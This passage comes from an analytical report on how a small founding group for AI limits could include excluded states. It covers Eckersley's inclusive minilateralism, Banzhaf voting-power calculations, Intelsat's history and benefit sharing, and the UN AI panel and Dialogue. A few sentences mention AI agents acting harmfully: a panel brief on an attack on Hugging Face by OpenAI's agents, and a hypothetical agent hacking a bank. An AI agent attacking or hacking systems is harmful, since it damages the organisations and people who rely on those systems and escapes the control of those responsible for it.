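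With open criteria, a government knows what it must do to join, but it may still be kept out if every member must consent. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a qualified applicant, the applicant has an 81 per cent chance of getting in when there are two members and a 35 per cent chance when there are ten. The group could instead admit any applicant that meets the criteria unless two thirds of the members object. The founders might then have to admit a rival, and they would probably insist that new members not get a veto.

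### Eckersley's inclusive minilateralism

Observers and applicants have no vote. In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), Robyn Eckersley, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, proposed that a small group include some of the weaker states from the start. She was responding to calls for climate talks among the major emitters only.

Eckersley thought that talks among all states were unlikely to produce a treaty in time, but that a club of big emitters would be unjust and would probably serve its own interests. She recommended "inclusive minilateralism", a small council that represents the states most responsible for climate change, those most capable of dealing with it and those most vulnerable to it. The council would be part of the UN climate convention and answer to all its members. Falkner lists her among the supporters of climate clubs, alongside Nordhaus,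 but Nordhaus's club reserves no places for vulnerable countries.

Adding vulnerable states doesn't have to weaken climate rules. Small island states want deeper emissions cuts than most large emitters do, and at Paris they pressed for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Broader membership usually means weaker rules because the added members are reluctant, but these states would be among the keenest.

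The United States and China are the states most responsible for the danger from AI. They are also the most able to reduce it, along with the four main chip suppliers and Britain, which has an experienced testing institute.

Scientists can predict which coasts will flood, but it is harder to say which states are most vulnerable to AI, because that depends on the danger. Cyberattacks threaten countries with old software and few specialists. Automation threatens countries such as the Philippines that earn a lot from call centres. If people lost control of an advanced system, everyone might be about equally vulnerable, and the criterion would not favour any state. Some vulnerable countries may want faster access to AI more than stricter limits on it, so giving them seats could make the rules stricter or weaker.

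### Who would choose the representatives

It would be better to let the excluded states choose their own representatives, because the founders could pick friendly governments. The UN's five regional groups already put forward candidates for many elected seats, and each could elect one state to the founding group for a fixed term. With two founders and five elected states, the group would have seven governments and 21 pairs of governments instead of one. Talks would be slower than between the two founders alone, but much faster than among all 193 UN members.

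This method would need two adjustments. China belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, so it should not vote there if it already has its own seat. Elections tend to favour large states. Japan and Brazil, for example, have been elected to the UN Security Council more often than any other country. A group that wants to represent the vulnerable would therefore have to reserve at least one seat for a small state. An existing coalition of small island states could elect that member.

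The representatives would also need technical advisers. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a UN scientific panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models or take a meaningful part in governing them. A delegate without advisers would depend on what the American and Chinese delegates chose to explain. The group should pay for the advisers and let the elected states choose them.

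Elections wouldn't bind the states that voted. If Kenya sat for Africa and accepted a rule, Ghana could still refuse it.

### What a vote is worth

A seat gives a state influence only if its votes can change the result. The Banzhaf index measures this influence by counting how often each member can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. A member's voting power is its share of the total count for all members.

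Suppose that five members have 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 votes, and that a measure needs 51. They can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. The largest member's votes are needed to reach 51 in 11 of these, the second largest's in 5 and each small member's in 3. Out of the total of 25 cases, the shares of power are therefore 44 per cent, 20 per cent and 12 per cent for each small member.

If a measure also needs the support of three members, the counts become 10 for the largest member and 4 for each of the others. The table shows what happens if one or both of the largest members also get a veto.

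| Rule | Largest member | Second largest | Each small member | Coalitions that can pass a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 44% | 20% | 12% | 13 of 32 |
| 51 votes and three members | 38% | 15% | 15% | 12 of 32 |
| The same, with a veto for the largest | 48% | 13% | 13% | 11 of 32 |
| The same, with vetoes for the two largest | 41% | 41% | 6% | 7 of 32 |

The three-member rule removes only one winning coalition, the two largest members alone, who now need at least one small member to agree. The four members other than the largest could already outvote it if they all united, and the rule doesn't make that easier.

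The largest member therefore has somewhat less reason to join. If membership was worth 5 a year to it under the simpler rule, and each measure the small members blocked reduced that value by 2, it would still join expecting two blocked measures a year, but not three. Two rivals may seldom agree on something that every small member opposes, so the loss could be small. It would be greatest in an emergency, when the two largest members wanted to tighten a limit quickly. The group could exempt temporary emergency measures from the rule.

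A great power would probably also demand a veto, so that the others could never outvote it. If the largest member had a veto in addition to the three-member rule, both it and the small members would have more power than under the simple 51-vote rule, but the second largest member's power would fall from 20 to 13 per cent. If the United States were the largest member and China the second largest, China would be very unlikely to accept that.

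Giving both founders vetoes cuts each small member's share of voting power to 6 per cent. The small members keep even that only because the three-member rule stops the two founders from passing measures by themselves. More vetoes also make every decision harder to take.

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, so it ignores alliances and threats. A small state that depends on a founder for chips might vote as the founder wishes and have no real power. Guaranteeing its chip supply for its full term would reduce that risk.

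### How Intelsat's founders gave up control

The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, gave up part of their control. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, covers Intelsat's early history. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. This definition is close to that of HLMI but leaves out physical work.

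The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964, after two years of preparation and negotiation. The United States had kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, which gave them more bargaining power and was faster than separate talks. Giving seats to groups of states may therefore slow negotiations less than critics fear.

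Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so these decisions needed at least one European vote. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for budgets, contracts, launches and some other matters. The Europeans could delay those decisions, but they couldn't block them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States.

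Forethought takes the voting rules as evidence that allies can have meaningful influence while the United States keeps primary control. Members made most decisions unanimously, which fits that reading, but unanimity would also be common if the allies saw no point in opposing a member with a permanent majority.

The founders called the 1964 agreement interim and promised to replace it. It required the United States to convene a conference, and it required the permanent agreement to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and to let every party contribute to policy. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the satellites, and gave each country one vote in a new assembly, although weighted voting remained for much of the organisation's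 business. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, lost that role over the following years.

The renegotiation gave other countries real power, but it came eight and a half years after the founding. By then Intelsat had chosen its satellites and achieved global coverage. Forethought explains that this suited the United States, which cared most about the early decisions and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for control over them. If the most important decisions about AGI also come early, states that join later could get a large share of the vote in an organisation that has few important decisions left to make.

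The American government accepted the bargain partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. Forethought acknowledges that a government that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to promise a renegotiation.

A founding group on AI should set a review date much sooner than Intelsat's, and a failed review should have consequences. The treaty could let the founders' extra votes or vetoes expire after, say, three years unless a majority of all members renewed them. The safety limits would stay in place either way, because if the whole agreement expired, a dispute over votes could end a cap on training. A founder might leave rather than lose its veto, so the expiry date would have to be one it could accept at the start.

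### Where the comparison stops

Forethought suggests that an AGI project could begin with a few founders who have full access to the technology and later admit other members with less access. It doesn't claim that an international project is desirable. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, adds draft treaty text and argues that most of the gains would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI development and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Allies would need enough voting power to stop a founder from misusing the system, a much more demanding task than Intelsat's members had.

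Satellites also had less military importance than AGI would, and armed forces built separate systems for secret information. Governments funded much of the early satellite research, and the American government controlled all the rockets. Private companies, by contrast, own most AI chips. The United States also depends more on Taiwan and the Netherlands for these chips than it did on any ally for satellite technology. Forethought points out that this dependence would give the allies more bargaining power but could slow the talks.

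Intelsat was also an agreement to build something its members wanted, so it is weak evidence about whether states would accept a cap on what they may build. It left out its founders' main rival, the Soviet Union, which set up its own satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, but China's AI developers are only months behind, so a similar group of allies couldn't count on its rival staying unimportant. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for an allied project than for a US–China cap.

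### Sharing the benefits

Some governments may care less about having a voice than about access to the technology. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) compares what governments said at the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Universal access to AI was the recurring theme that Ayalew and colleagues thought could produce commitments.

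Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to its technical information. Members that invested more also got more contracts if their companies offered competitive prices and quality, so richer members could expect most of the contracts. Poorer countries gained more from a rule that Intelsat had to charge every country the same price for the same service. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too, without parliaments having to approve aid money every year. The drawback was that rich members gradually lost interest in the organisation, and they privatised it in 2001.

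A founding group could use a similar rule for AI, requiring developers that want a licence in member states to offer tools for medicine, farming or teaching to all countries at the same price, or at a lower one in poor countries. Forethought argues that an AGI project may need to share benefits with non-members so that members don't become overwhelmingly dominant. It also expects very large gains to make agreement easier, because even a small fraction would be worth a lot.

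The sums under discussion are much smaller. At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also proposed a global fund for building AI skills and capacity. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the fund's initial target is about $3 billion and that the summit's declaration named no donors.

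At the illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, $3 billion would pay for about 171,000 H100 chips for a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. But if five regions divided the chips equally, each would have about 34,000, enough for a GPT-5-sized training run in roughly three weeks on the assumptions used earlier. The fund would be too small to close the gap with the United States, but it could still create new builders that a cap would have to include. A group with a cap should therefore share services, or put the regional pools under the same inspections as its members' own data centres.

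Sharing benefits doesn't give a country any control over the AI systems it receives. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for some control in Bridgetown. Berliner Zeitung reports that she wants buyers to get the right to shut down any AI system they purchase, and that she thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Barbados is too small a market to impose these terms by itself, but a founding group could require every licensed developer to offer them. Barbados would then have some power over its own systems without a seat in the group.

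### The UN panel and dialogue

Eckersley's council would have answered to the UN climate convention. For AI, the nearest substitutes are the scientific panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly created in August 2025.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, which the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore present the evidence on a limit on AI training without telling governments to adopt one.

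The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all UN members, companies, researchers and civil society. Two ambassadors lead it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and presented a preliminary report in July. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A full report is due in 2027.

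The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before. This wider participation produced little agreement on rules. The co-chairs' summary in September identified broad areas of agreement, such as the need to protect children and to help countries that lack computing power, but it also recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

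De Mooij (2026), in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, sees such disagreement as a drawback of the universal membership that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy. The United States and China both sent representatives to Geneva, but they were reluctant to commit to collective action, according to Komaitis (2026) in *The Internet Had a North Star*. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. By late November there was no evidence that either the United States or China would take part.

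### Whether a small group could report to them

The 2025 resolution doesn't stop a founding group from sending its findings to the panel or presenting its work at the Dialogue. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future*, similarly suggests that the network of AI safety institutes could work with the panel on what to measure and how. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines, though it couldn't counter American and Chinese dominance.

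Such reports would do little to hold the group accountable. The panel can't inspect a data centre, so it would depend on what the group chose to disclose. The Dialogue has two days a year to cover all of AI governance and can't reject a report. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, while a cap on training would have to cover defence laboratories too.

Their mandates may also change soon. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" of the priorities for AI governance. The talks will feed into a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide how the panel and the Dialogue continue. The review would be the obvious time to ask for a formal procedure for receiving reports from smaller groups.

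Without waiting for the UN, a founding group could adopt a treaty that requires members to respond publicly to the panel's findings within 90 days. The treaty could also require them to hold a review conference if the General Assembly passed a resolution asking for one, perhaps no more than once every two years. Excluded states have a large majority in the Assembly, so they could make the founders meet again, but the Assembly couldn't rewrite the rules or cancel a safety limit.
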